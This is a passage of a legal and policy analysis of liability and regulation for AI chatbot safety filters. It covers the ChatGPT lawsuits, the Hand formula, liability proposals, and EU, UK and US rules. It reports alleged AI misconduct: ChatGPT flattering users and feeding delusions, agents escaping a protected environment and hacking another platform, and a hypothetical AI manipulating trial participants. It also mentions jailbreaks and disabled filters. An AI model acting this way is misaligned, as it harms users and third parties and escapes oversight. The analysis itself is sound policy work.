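In their request for coordination, the plaintiffs focus mostly on the chatbot's design. They allege that ChatGPT flattered users, stored intimate details about them, imitated human empathy and kept conversations going, and that OpenAI released it without reasonable safety testing or guardrails. A better filter might have interrupted some of these conversations, but it would not have changed how the model behaved in the rest. A court could therefore find the model defective even if it found the filter reasonable.

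*The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a service, which would put it outside strict products liability. The court hearing the coordinated cases could be the first to decide whether a general-purpose chatbot is a product or a service.

Who has to prove what depends on whether the claim is for a defective product or for negligence. In California, a plaintiff can prove a defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Raines make this argument, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. Alternatively, a plaintiff can show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. In an ordinary negligence claim, the plaintiff has to prove that the developer was careless,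 mostly with evidence that the developer holds.

The proceeding has moved slowly. Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers on 4 August 2026 and warned them to work together without undue delay (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)).

A related case continues in federal court. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in 2025, and his estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss the suit or pause it in favour of the state cases. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he refused in April 2026 because the state proceedings would not resolve every claim. According to Courthouse News, he accused OpenAI of "repeatedly" misstating the law. The procedural ruling did not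 address whether OpenAI had been careless.

### What the developer could have known

When a user injures a stranger, the developer can argue that it had no way to know what the user planned. OpenAI makes this argument about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people.

Vandana Joshi, whose husband was a victim of the mass shooting at Florida State University (FSU), sued OpenAI and the accused gunman in May 2026 in *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*. State authorities say ChatGPT told the accused gunman which time and place would put the most people at risk, and what gun and ammunition to use. OpenAI denied any wrongdoing (PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*).

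OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a woman's suit over the Florida State University shooting. The company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The common law partly supports OpenAI on the duty to warn. People generally don't have to warn strangers about someone else's plans. In 1976 California's highest court made an exception for therapists, who must take reasonable steps to protect anyone a patient is likely to attack. Some courts elsewhere have refused to follow that ruling. The drawback of extending this duty to chatbots is that the police would mainly receive reports on harmless conversations, because most flags for rare harms are wrong.

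The plaintiffs can bring a claim about the filter itself without showing that OpenAI knew about this gunman. They can argue that OpenAI should have expected some user to plan a shooting, and that a reasonable filter would have blocked an answer about when a building is busiest once the same conversation had turned to mass shootings. OpenAI could answer that each question looked harmless by itself, so it matters whether the filter checked whole conversations or single messages.

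A plaintiff can more easily prove that a company knew of a danger if someone had reported it. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced her ex-boyfriend's delusions while he stalked her. She also alleges that the company acknowledged her abuse report but never followed it up (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*). OpenAI says it first learned of the situation on 8 April and suspended his account that day. A San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep the account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*).

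That emergency order did not decide who was at fault. The two sides disagree about when OpenAI found out, and a dated log of incoming reports might settle it. A court can decide such a case without estimating the filter's error rate, because the alleged fault is failing to respond to a warning about one identified user.

### Suits over what companies promised

State attorneys general have mostly taken a different approach. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts, using the same outside lawyers and much of the same text. Florida had sued in June. The main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

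The states cite safeguards that are easy to get around, insufficient testing before new releases, and warnings from whistleblowers. They also object to the minimum ages of 12 and 13 that OpenAI claimed for its app, and allege that it collected children's data without proper consent. The suits are too new for any court to have ruled on any of these allegations.

A deception claim depends on whether the filter matches the developer's own promises. A company that advertised "strong protections for teenagers" could lose even if its filter was the best on the market, and a poor filter might not make a company liable if it had promised nothing. This gives developers a reason to say less about safety. Precise statements should carry less risk, since "our filter missed 5% of the attacks in this test" is hard to call misleading if it is true and the test is described fairly.

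Four nonprofits filed a broader suit in November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, seeking a court order rather than damages. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that in July hundreds of AI agents escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI did not discover this for days. No user had asked the agents to attack anyone, so filters on users' requests cover only part of the risk.

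### The Hand formula

Once a court has found a duty, it has to decide whether a missing precaution was worth taking. The best-known test comes from a 1947 case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the worker who should have been aboard was ashore. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for leaving it unattended. He reasoned that a precaution is due if its burden is less than the loss it would prevent, weighted by probability:

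B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, L is the size of the loss, and P is the probability of the loss. A precaution seldom removes a risk completely, so for a filter upgrade, P has to be the amount by which the upgrade lowers the probability of the loss.

In a hypothetical case, a better filter costs a developer $3 million a year and wrongly blocks uses worth another $1 million, for a total burden of $4 million. The filter is meant to prevent a disaster that would cause $10 billion of harm.

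| Cut in the yearly chance of disaster | Expected loss averted per year | Is the upgrade due? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | $10 million | Yes |
| 0.04 percentage points | $4 million | Exactly balanced |
| 0.01 percentage points | $1 million | No |

The developer is careless in the first row and careful in the last, although the two rows differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Its filter, its costs and the possible disaster are the same in both.

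No one can measure P that finely. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 0.1%, it happens about once in a thousand years, so a decade without one proves almost nothing. Tests provide only part of the answer. Suppose they show that the upgrade reduces an expert attacker's chance of success from 20% to 10%. Suppose also that someone able and willing to cause the disaster needs only to beat the filter. If the chance that such a person tries in a given year is 1 in 100, the upgrade cuts the yearly risk by 0.1 percentage points, and reasonable care requires it. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the cut is 0.01 points, and reasonable care does not require it. Two honest experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten about how likely such an attempt is.

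The formula is more useful for cheap precautions. For almost a year, Anthropic failed to notice that its biological weapons filters were switched off on its contractors' platforms. The formula would require a routine check costing $50,000 a year, again an invented figure, if the check reduced the yearly chance of the same disaster by just 1 in 200,000. Experts whose estimates of the risk from terrorists differ tenfold might still agree that the check would do that. A plaintiff would therefore do better to identify a cheap step that the developer left out than to argue that the whole filter should have been stronger.

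For expensive upgrades, the outcome may depend on who has to prove P. If the injured person has to prove it, uncertainty favors the developer. California's risk-benefit test for products instead requires the manufacturer to justify its design, so uncertainty counts against the developer. Article 17 of the EU copyright directive similarly requires platforms to prove that they made their best efforts.

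The formula accounts for overblocking, because the burden includes the $1 million of wrongly blocked uses. But the users who lost that money are not parties to the case. Their losses appear only in the developer's defence, and the developer has a strong incentive to give a high estimate.

### The T.J. Hooper and industry custom

Developers will often argue that their filter was as good as everyone else's. Judge Learned Hand dealt with a similar defence in a 1932 case, *The T.J. Hooper*. In 1928, two tugs towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast met a gale, and the barges sank. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed the weather warnings that had sent other tugs into shelter. The tug owners argued that tug companies did not generally supply radios.

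Hand accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new equipment. He held that courts must ultimately decide what is required. Custom is therefore evidence of reasonable care. A developer that does less than its competitors will struggle to show that it took reasonable care, but matching them does not guarantee that a court will find its care sufficient.

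He also observed that there was no settled custom about radios, since some tugs had them and others did not. Safeguards varied similarly among frontier developers in the summer of 2026, when FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the Anthropic and OpenAI models it tested but found many for Google's and SpaceXAI's. A judge could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's results as evidence of what was possible, or start from a published benchmark such as FAR.AI's Minimal Standard.

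The comparison with radios is limited because a tug owner could buy and install one quickly, whereas the strongest AI safeguards seem to have taken more than a year of repeated testing. A better equivalent is an inexpensive method that a competitor has already published, such as Anthropic's probe, although even that needs training data and adjustment for each model.

Courts also judge conduct by what people could reasonably have known at the time. AISI's automated attack became public in February 2026. A developer whose filter failed against it in January 2026 may have done nothing wrong, but a developer whose filter is still vulnerable years later would need a good explanation.

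### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks negligence law will let developers off too easily. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of a company that does all the standard training, red-teaming and evaluation before releasing a model. Someone then jailbreaks the model and uses it to run a huge internet scam. Weil expects the developer to escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the guardrails were unlikely to hold.

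Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a court can hold that an industry's standard precautions were inadequate. The victim of a scam still has to identify a better precaution and prove that it would have prevented the scam. If the scam relied on a new kind of jailbreak, there may not have been a better precaution.

Weil adds that courts ask narrow questions about breach. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk or needed such a large vehicle. He expects courts to treat AI the same way, examining a developer's tests and filters but seldom its decision to release the model. If he is right, a victim would struggle to argue that a competitor should have held back its model because Anthropic held back its own. In *Garcia*, Conway based the duty of care on the release of the app but did not hold that releasing it was careless.

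He would therefore make developers strictly liable for foreseeable harm from the special dangers of advanced AI, as the law does with people who keep tigers. He argues that this leaves the decision to the people who know most about the risks. He answers the objection that strict liability would slow innovation by arguing that developers would slow down only when their expected liability began to rival the benefits, and that society should want caution at that point.

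That answer assumes that developers also feel the full benefits. With filters they may not, so strict liability could encourage overblocking. If the upgrade in the invented case cut the yearly risk by 0.035 points, it would not be worth having, because it would avert $3.5 million of expected harm at a total burden of $4 million. A strictly liable developer would still install it, paying $3 million to save $3.5 million, unless the blocked users made it bear their $1 million loss by cancelling subscriptions or demanding refunds.

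Bankruptcy has the opposite effect. A company worth $1 billion cannot pay for $10 billion of harm. If the $3 million upgrade cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it would reduce the company's own expected loss by only $1 million, so the company would not buy it. This also weakens negligence liability.

Weil's solution is punitive damages for near misses. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer severe side effects. The court would award compensation for those injuries and add damages for the much larger catastrophe the same behaviour could have caused. This works only if near misses are common. He calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every real catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount, but with only 10 they would probably not be enough.

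A court setting such punitive damages would have to estimate how likely the larger catastrophe was, even though strict liability makes that estimate unnecessary for ordinary compensation. Weil acknowledges that better methods for assessing these risks are still needed.

### Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for liability. He argues that it is flexible enough for models that people use for almost anything, and that it accounts for benefits to others better than strict liability does. He would change it in two ways.

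He would extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injuries if a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. If an AI agent committed fraud on its own, the victims could then bring a claim even if nobody was physically hurt.

Ramakrishnan's other proposed change is a malfunction doctrine borrowed from products liability. When a new bottle explodes in someone's hand, the injured person does not have to find out what went wrong at the factory. Similarly, he would let a case go to the jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model's behaviour closely resembled an intentional wrong or crime, or clearly violated legitimate expectations of safe performance.

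For filters, this would help most with simple failures. If a chatbot answered a plain question about making a nerve agent, the victim could get to a jury without first finding out whether someone had switched off the filter. But few people would legitimately expect a filter to withstand an attack that needed 660,000 automated queries. In cases between these extremes, judges would have to decide what people may expect of a filter, which is nearly the same as deciding the standard of care.

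Ramakrishnan also warns that liability gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose new risks, even though society depends on them to find those risks. In *Raine*, for example, the family can cite 377 flags because OpenAI ran a system that scored Adam's messages and kept the results. A developer that never scored messages for self-harm would have left no such record. A court could reduce this incentive by treating a missing monitor as evidence of carelessness, but only for dangers that others have already recognised.

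He concludes that liability is inadequate on its own and in some respects perverse. He wants government bodies or independent experts to have the power to check, before any injury occurs, that developers are investigating and reducing their risks. Others would go further and shield developers from liability if they pass an outside audit.

### Should users' crimes be the developer's problem?

Some argue that developers should be less liable for harm caused by a user's deliberate misuse. The most complete American example of such a limit is the 2005 law that protects gun makers and dealers from most suits over crimes committed with their products. A similar law for AI would end many of the cases about shootings and stalking. It might also end a suit over an alleged murder plot in North Carolina, in which the plaintiff says ChatGPT wrote a wife a "personalized plan" for killing her husband (Law360's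 *ChatGPT Murder Plot*).

There are good reasons to limit a developer's liability for crimes committed with its AI. The criminal chose to commit the crime, and the developer serves many lawful users for each dangerous one. A developer that had to pay for every such crime might refuse any request that could help a criminal, including much of what nurses, chemists and security engineers ask. Ramakrishnan's argument about benefits to others also supports some limit.

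Weil rejects the comparison with guns. He argues that nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas AI developers are building safeguards that try to separate legitimate from harmful use. These safeguards make mistakes, as biologists who use Claude have found, but they work well enough to make complete immunity from liability hard to justify. With such immunity, a developer that could easily block a dangerous request would have no legal reason to do so.

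Anthropic suggested a middle position in a 2024 letter about a California bill. A developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practices and the shortfall contributed materially to the harm, even if someone else had misused the model. Weil objects that best practices may not be good enough when the underlying problems are unsolved.

The table applies four of these rules to hypothetical failures that led to someone's injury. The entries are the likely results, assuming the developer's failure can be linked to the injury.

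| Failure | Ordinary negligence | Negligence with a malfunction rule | Strict liability | Shield like the gun law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A filter is off by mistake, and a plain question gets a dangerous answer | Liable, if the victim can prove the mistake | Goes to a jury without that proof | Liable | Probably not liable |
| A developer ignores a working jailbreak report for six months | Probably liable | Probably liable | Liable | Probably not liable |
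| A new automated attack defeats the best filter available | Not liable | Probably not liable | Liable | Not liable |

The choice between negligence and strict liability matters most in the last row. Strict liability would make the developer pay, which would compensate the victim and give the company a reason to invent new safeguards. It would also punish a company that had used every known safeguard, though a court might still think the company should have kept the model off the market.

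## What regulators' rules now demand of filters

Courts judge a filter after somebody has been hurt, but regulators could set a maximum error rate in advance. None of the main rules for online platforms or AI developers does so. Some require companies to publish figures on their errors or to follow their own safety plans. Others require measures that are proportionate or match the state of the art. Bills now before the US Congress would let the government block dangerous models, and one would require approval before release.

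### Published error rates under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's general law on online platforms, has applied in full since February 2024. Article 15 requires all but the smallest services to report on their moderation at least once a year. For automated tools, the report must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error", as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must break these figures down by language.

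The Act does not define accuracy. The invented service from the first section handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and its operator could report any of these figures:

- The filter classifies about 99.95% of exchanges correctly.
- It wrongly blocks about 0.05% of harmless exchanges.
- It catches 95% of harmful exchanges.
- About 98% of its blocks are wrong.

All four figures describe the same filter at the same threshold. A company that wants to look good will publish the first, which is also the least informative. To get comparable reports, a regulator would have to ask for precision and recall by name and specify the sample companies use to calculate them.

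People also have to judge which blocks were wrong. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* argues that counts of what an automated system removed cannot show its errors, because the system keeps no record of them. A platform could use successful appeals instead of reviewing decisions, but YouTube's dispute figures leave out the many users who have a good case and never complain.

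The DSA imposes further duties on very large platforms. They must assess the risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content and risks to free expression, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. They must also pay for an independent audit each year of whether they have met their duties. A platform that made many errors could still pass the audit if it reported them properly and could defend its measures as reasonable.

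Although the DSA does not explicitly require platforms to filter, Enarsson (2025) finds in *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised* that recent EU laws effectively require advanced moderation that combines automation with human oversight, because platforms are expected to act quickly and also consider context.

### Fifty million reversed decisions

The DSA's rules on complaints have produced more evidence than its rules on accuracy. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to a platform, free of charge, after it restricts their post or account. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform may not decide by automated means alone.

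*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports European Commission figures showing that users contested 165 million moderation decisions in this way during the law's first two years, and that platforms reversed about 30% of them, nearly 50 million. This is strong evidence that appeals correct a very large number of mistakes. The 30% is not an error rate for filters, because the total includes decisions by human moderators and the users who complain are not a random sample of those whom platforms restrict. A platform may also reverse a defensible decision because doing so is easier than defending it.

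The Commission also found that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms rather than removing content reported as illegal, according to Agence Europe's *In Europe DSA has been used past 2 years*. Much of the affected content is presumably spam, which few users would miss. But a platform can therefore widen its filter by rewriting its terms, without any change in the law. AI developers likewise set their own rules when they write a usage policy, and most of the requests their filters block are legal to make.

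Outsiders can't easily check whether a person took part in deciding a complaint. In January 2026 a member of the European Parliament asked the Commission how it reviews and enforces the ban on purely automated decisions (European Parliament, *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, 2026). A reviewer who approves hundreds of the software's recommendations an hour might satisfy the ban's wording but would do little for the user.

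Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users access to outside bodies, which national regulators certify as independent. Their decisions do not bind the platform, but it must take part in good faith and normally pays the fees. DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (2026) reports that the bodies had together handled complaints from all 27 member states about more than a dozen platforms.

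Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, overturned platforms' decisions in more than three quarters of its first 1,500 or so rulings. Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute* explains that some of the overturned decisions were not wrong, so the figure overstates how often platforms made mistakes. The share also varies by subject. In the centre's latest figures, it disagreed with about 65% of removals in a narrower set of cases, those under platforms' rules on restricted goods and services.

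The main obstacle has been getting the disputed content. YouTube supplied none, so the centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes between November 2024 and August 2025, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. Platforms have also mostly been unable or unwilling to hand over the material behind account suspensions. Tech Policy Press' *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up* reports that platforms, dispute bodies, national regulators and the Commission are discussing common standards to solve this.

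An outside body reviewing bans for AI users would face the same obstacle, probably in a worse form. To decide whether Anthropic was right to ban an account, it would need the conversations that led to the ban, which may contain private matters or, if the ban was correct, dangerous instructions. A right to independent review therefore requires AI companies to preserve and disclose the evidence, with secure handling for the few cases involving weapons.

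The DSA probably does not help someone whose question a chatbot refuses, because its complaint rights protect people who post content on platforms, and a private question to an AI model is not a post.

### Ofcom's balance between precision and recall

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has written the most specific rule on how to set a filter. The UK's Online Safety Act requires services to protect users from illegal content, and Ofcom publishes codes of practice that recommend how to do this. In May 2026 it announced a measure against intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones. Services covered by the measure had until 30 September to start using hash matching or prove they had equally effective safeguards, according to MLex's *Online platforms face UK deadline to curb spread of illegal deepfakes* (2026).

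The filter compares uploads with hashes of known abusive images. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) says that perceptual matching should strike "an appropriate balance between precision and recall", and lists what a company should take into account when it configures the software:

- the risk of this kind of abuse on the service, including what the company knows about how common it is
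- the share of detected content that is a false positive
- how well the company's other systems identify false positives

The company has to review the balance at least every six months. It also has to keep a written record of how it chose the setting, what information it considered, and what it did after each review.

These factors suit the arithmetic of rare harms. The first accounts for the base rate. The second is the complement of precision, so the operator of the invented service would have to consider that 98% of its blocks are wrong, not just the reassuring 0.05%. The third matters because a wrong flag does little damage if a person corrects it before it affects the user.

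The measure also covers how companies handle matches. Some databases contain hashes that nobody has verified, for instance because a victim supplied the hash without sending the picture. The company must review the first upload that matches such a hash. It may remove later matches automatically if it has enough confidence in the software's results. Human moderators still have to check "an appropriate proportion" of detected content. When setting that proportion, the company considers how badly a missed image could hurt someone and how badly a mistaken removal could affect the uploader.

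If the company finds that a hash was not made from an abusive image, it should take reasonable steps to have it removed from the database. As with the NASA footage on YouTube, correcting one bad entry does far more good than deciding each complaint separately.

Ofcom does not say what balance is appropriate. In the invented service, the low threshold wrongly blocks ten times as many harmless exchanges as the middle one, but an operator could probably justify either under Ofcom's wording. A regulator could still tell from the written record whether the operator had compared them. A company that had never measured its false positives would clearly breach the recommendation.

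Under Ofcom's *Volume 4 illegal harms consultation*, companies that adopt the recommended measures are treated as complying with the relevant duty, and Ofcom does not take enforcement action against them for breaching it. *Holes not fixed*, from the children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation, reports civil society groups' worry that this protection could let companies remove safeguards that go beyond the codes. Any safe harbour based on a list carries this risk, because a company that already does more gains no legal benefit from continuing.

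In November 2026, Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026) recommended that certain services use technology that can detect previously unidentified child sexual abuse images. This software has to classify new images instead of matching known ones, which brings Ofcom closer to the problem AI developers face. The measures still have to go through Parliament, and Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on similar technology for a broader range of harms.

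### A minimum standard of accuracy without a maximum error rate

Another part of the Online Safety Act seems to promise a number. Ofcom can issue a Technology Notice, which orders a service to use accredited software against terrorism or child abuse content. For child abuse content, a notice can also require a company to use its "best endeavours" to develop or find suitable software. To win accreditation, software must meet "minimum standards of accuracy", and the final standards appeared in September as the UK government's *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026). (CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse.)

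Ofcom's draft *Minimum Standards of Accuracy* (2026), published in May, would require software to score at least 80 out of 100 on the objective for performance metrics, at least 40 on every other objective, and at least 60 overall. These scores grade the developer's evidence, so a score of 80 does not mean that the software classifies 80% of images correctly. An assessor gives each answer 5 points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, 1 point if it has notable limitations, and none if it is missing or misleading.

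The evidence must include the false positive rate, but the draft sets no limit on it. A filter that wrongly flags one harmless image in 100 could score as well as a filter that flags one in 100,000, if both developers tested equally thoroughly and could explain why the results made their filters suitable for use.

Ofcom's *Technical information relating to minimum standards of accuracy proposals* (2026) gives five sample questions for the objective on performance metrics. They cover overall performance, difficult cases, performance over time, the effect of different kinds of input, and confidence scores. Each is worth 5 points, so a developer could reach the 80% pass mark with full marks on four questions and nothing for the one on overall performance, which is the question that makes the false positive rate mandatory. The questions are only illustrations, and Ofcom could easily prevent this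 in the real scheme by making that question compulsory.

The questions are good, however. To get full marks on overall performance, a developer needs independent verification and must break down false positives by content type and language. The question on difficult cases covers where errors are more common and what the developer has done about them. To answer it honestly, an AI developer would have to report the errors that affect biologists and security engineers, which an overall average would hide.

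In December 2024, Ofcom asked in its *Technology Notices consultation* whether software that passed the audit should also undergo independent performance tests. Its *Annexes 11-14* listed metrics for which it might set thresholds. In May 2026, Ofcom rejected mandatory testing and advised the government to use the audit alone, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026).

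The responses to that consultation show that choosing a number would have been hard. Ofcom's *Consideration of additional stakeholder responses to our December 2024 Technology Notices Consultation* (2026) records that the National Crime Agency wanted test sets with explicit ratios of illegal to harmless material. Ofcom did not necessarily agree that a ratio should be fixed. It expected the software to operate mostly on harmless material, so a realistic test set might have to be heavily unbalanced. Google pointed out that definitions of terrorism content differ between companies and countries. The social network X wanted software to be evaluated continuously on its own service, but Ofcom has to accredit software before it knows which service might use it.

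Ofcom divided the decision in two. Accreditation establishes only that a developer has tested its software properly. When Ofcom considers a notice for a particular service, it decides separately whether using the software there would be necessary and proportionate. This is sensible, because the proportion of mistakes a filter makes varies greatly with the traffic. But it postpones deciding how much error is too much, and a company can learn nothing about that from the minimum standards alone.

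### Safeguards that hold under attack

The EU's AI Act regulates advanced AI models more directly. Companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk" must test them against attacks, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that, since the 2nd of that month, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

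A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes how to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reads the code's safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may influence expectations outside Europe. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires safeguards to be appropriate and "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking. It lists filtering a model's inputs and outputs as a possible safeguard. The chapter sets no limit on how many attacks a filter may miss, and no minimum time that an expert should need to defeat it.

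It assumes that safeguards will sometimes fail. A developer must define in advance what level of risk it considers acceptable, and leave a safety margin when comparing the model's risk with that level. The margin must allow for safeguards "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". If tests suggest that one expert attack in 100 succeeds, for example, a developer might assume one in 10 when deciding whether to release the model. It makes sense to include deactivation, because Anthropic's weapons filters were switched off on its contractors' platforms for almost a year without any attack.

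If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the developer must not go ahead. It has to add safeguards, restrict access or keep the model off the market, and then assess the risk again. The code therefore covers whether a developer should release a model at all, a question Gabriel Weil expects courts to avoid in negligence cases. The developer must also tell the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, why it considered the risk acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. A new automated attack could be one such condition.

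This suits unavoidable error better than a demand that filters never fail. Its weakness is that each company defines acceptable risk for itself. The definition has to be measurable and justified, and the Commission can challenge it, but two companies with similar models could still accept very different levels of risk.

The code's introductory recitals limit this freedom by saying that developers will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A regulator might apply that wording to results like FAR.AI's. A developer would have trouble calling its safeguards state of the art if testers easily found universal jailbreaks for its model but the same search found none for two competitors' models. Under the recitals, measures should also be proportionate to the risk, so a developer could argue that a less capable model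 needs less protection.

Two provisions address the problems researchers have had in reporting jailbreaks. A developer has to give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable model, and to a version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, and it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounty programmes have been much more restrictive. A recital also states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This could make companies less afraid of creating evidence against themselves, but a recital in a voluntary code would not bind a court in a damages case.

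### Laws that enforce a company's own plan

American states have mostly chosen to make developers publish their safety plans. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which is a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose similar duties from the start of 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, where fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

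Under these laws, a filter's errors matter mainly if they conflict with the developer's plan. Suppose one developer promises "safeguards appropriate to the risk of weapons misuse", and another promises not to release a model if outside experts find a universal jailbreak in 500 hours of testing. If the experts found such a jailbreak in each developer's model in the 300th hour and both developers released their models anyway, the second would be in breach but the first probably would not. The law can therefore penalize the developer that made the more informative promise, as suits for deception do. California reduces this problem somewhat by requiring plans to cover certain subjects, including how the developer decides whether its safeguards are adequate before release.

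SB 53 also covers only very large harms. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The teenagers' suicides that led to lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI would not qualify, even if a filter had performed very badly.

The deadlines for reporting incidents also start late. When a model is misused, California's definition of a reportable incident requires actual harm from a catastrophic risk. If a researcher shows that a jailbreak produces usable weapons instructions, the filter has a serious fault, but the developer need not report it if nobody has used the instructions. Regulators benefit most from learning about misses before anyone is hurt, and they would learn much earlier if developers had to report confirmed universal jailbreaks.

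Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A company with a vague plan will pass easily if auditors only compare its conduct with that plan. The audits could supply much of the evidence that developers now keep to themselves if auditors also test whether the plan's claims about its filters are true.

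### Approval before release

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three major proposals for frontier AI that were before Congress in early December 2026. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Three proposals differ in what they would require of developers. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

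An approval rule gives the developer a definite answer before release. It also moves the choice of an acceptable error rate from the developer to the agency. The agency has to accept some rate of misses, even if it never publishes one, because no filter will meet a requirement of zero misses.

Officials may also be too strict about harmful requests that a filter misses. An agency will have to explain its decision to Congress if a model it approved helps someone build a weapon, but if it insists on a filter that blocks most toxicology questions, the affected hospitals may never learn why. The June export controls on Fable 5 suggest this worry is reasonable, since the filter Anthropic added before the government lifted the controls blocked harmless programming requests more often.

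Approval also depends on what testers know at the time. AISI's automated attack defeated filters that had survived earlier testing programmes, and a model approved a month before would have had the same weakness. Under an approval system, regulators would need the power to reopen their decisions, and developers would have to report new attacks promptly.

### The case for vague standards and the case against

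Words such as "appropriate" and "state of the art" have one clear advantage over numbers because what they require changes with the technology. Anthropic's prototype weapons filter refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, but about a year later a production version flagged only 0.05% of queries. A legal maximum for refusals based on the prototype would soon have allowed very poor filters. A fixed limit on misses can instead become too strict, because a new attack can suddenly make it impossible to meet.

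A single number would also hold services with different risks to the same standard. A filter's miss matters less when the model is weak and can only repeat a school textbook than when it can plan an experiment. Ofcom's difficulty in choosing a test set shows that even a precise percentage means little until somebody specifies the traffic it applies to.

The main argument against vague standards is that a company can't tell whether it complies. If it expects a penalty for visible misses and none for wrong blocks, the cautious response is to lower the threshold for blocking. Some of the online services that Urban and colleagues studied reasoned this way about copyright notices. Vagueness also favours large developers, which can afford lawyers and discussions with the regulator. And it lets officials decide after an incident that a filter they had never objected to was inadequate.

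Neither argument settles the matter, because a rule can set precise procedures without setting a precise result. Ofcom's hash-matching measure lets the company decide how to balance false positives against missed matches, but specifies which errors to count, how often to review them and what to record. A developer can check at any time whether it has done these things. A court can then judge whether the recorded reasons were sensible, without having to reconstruct them from e-mails years later.

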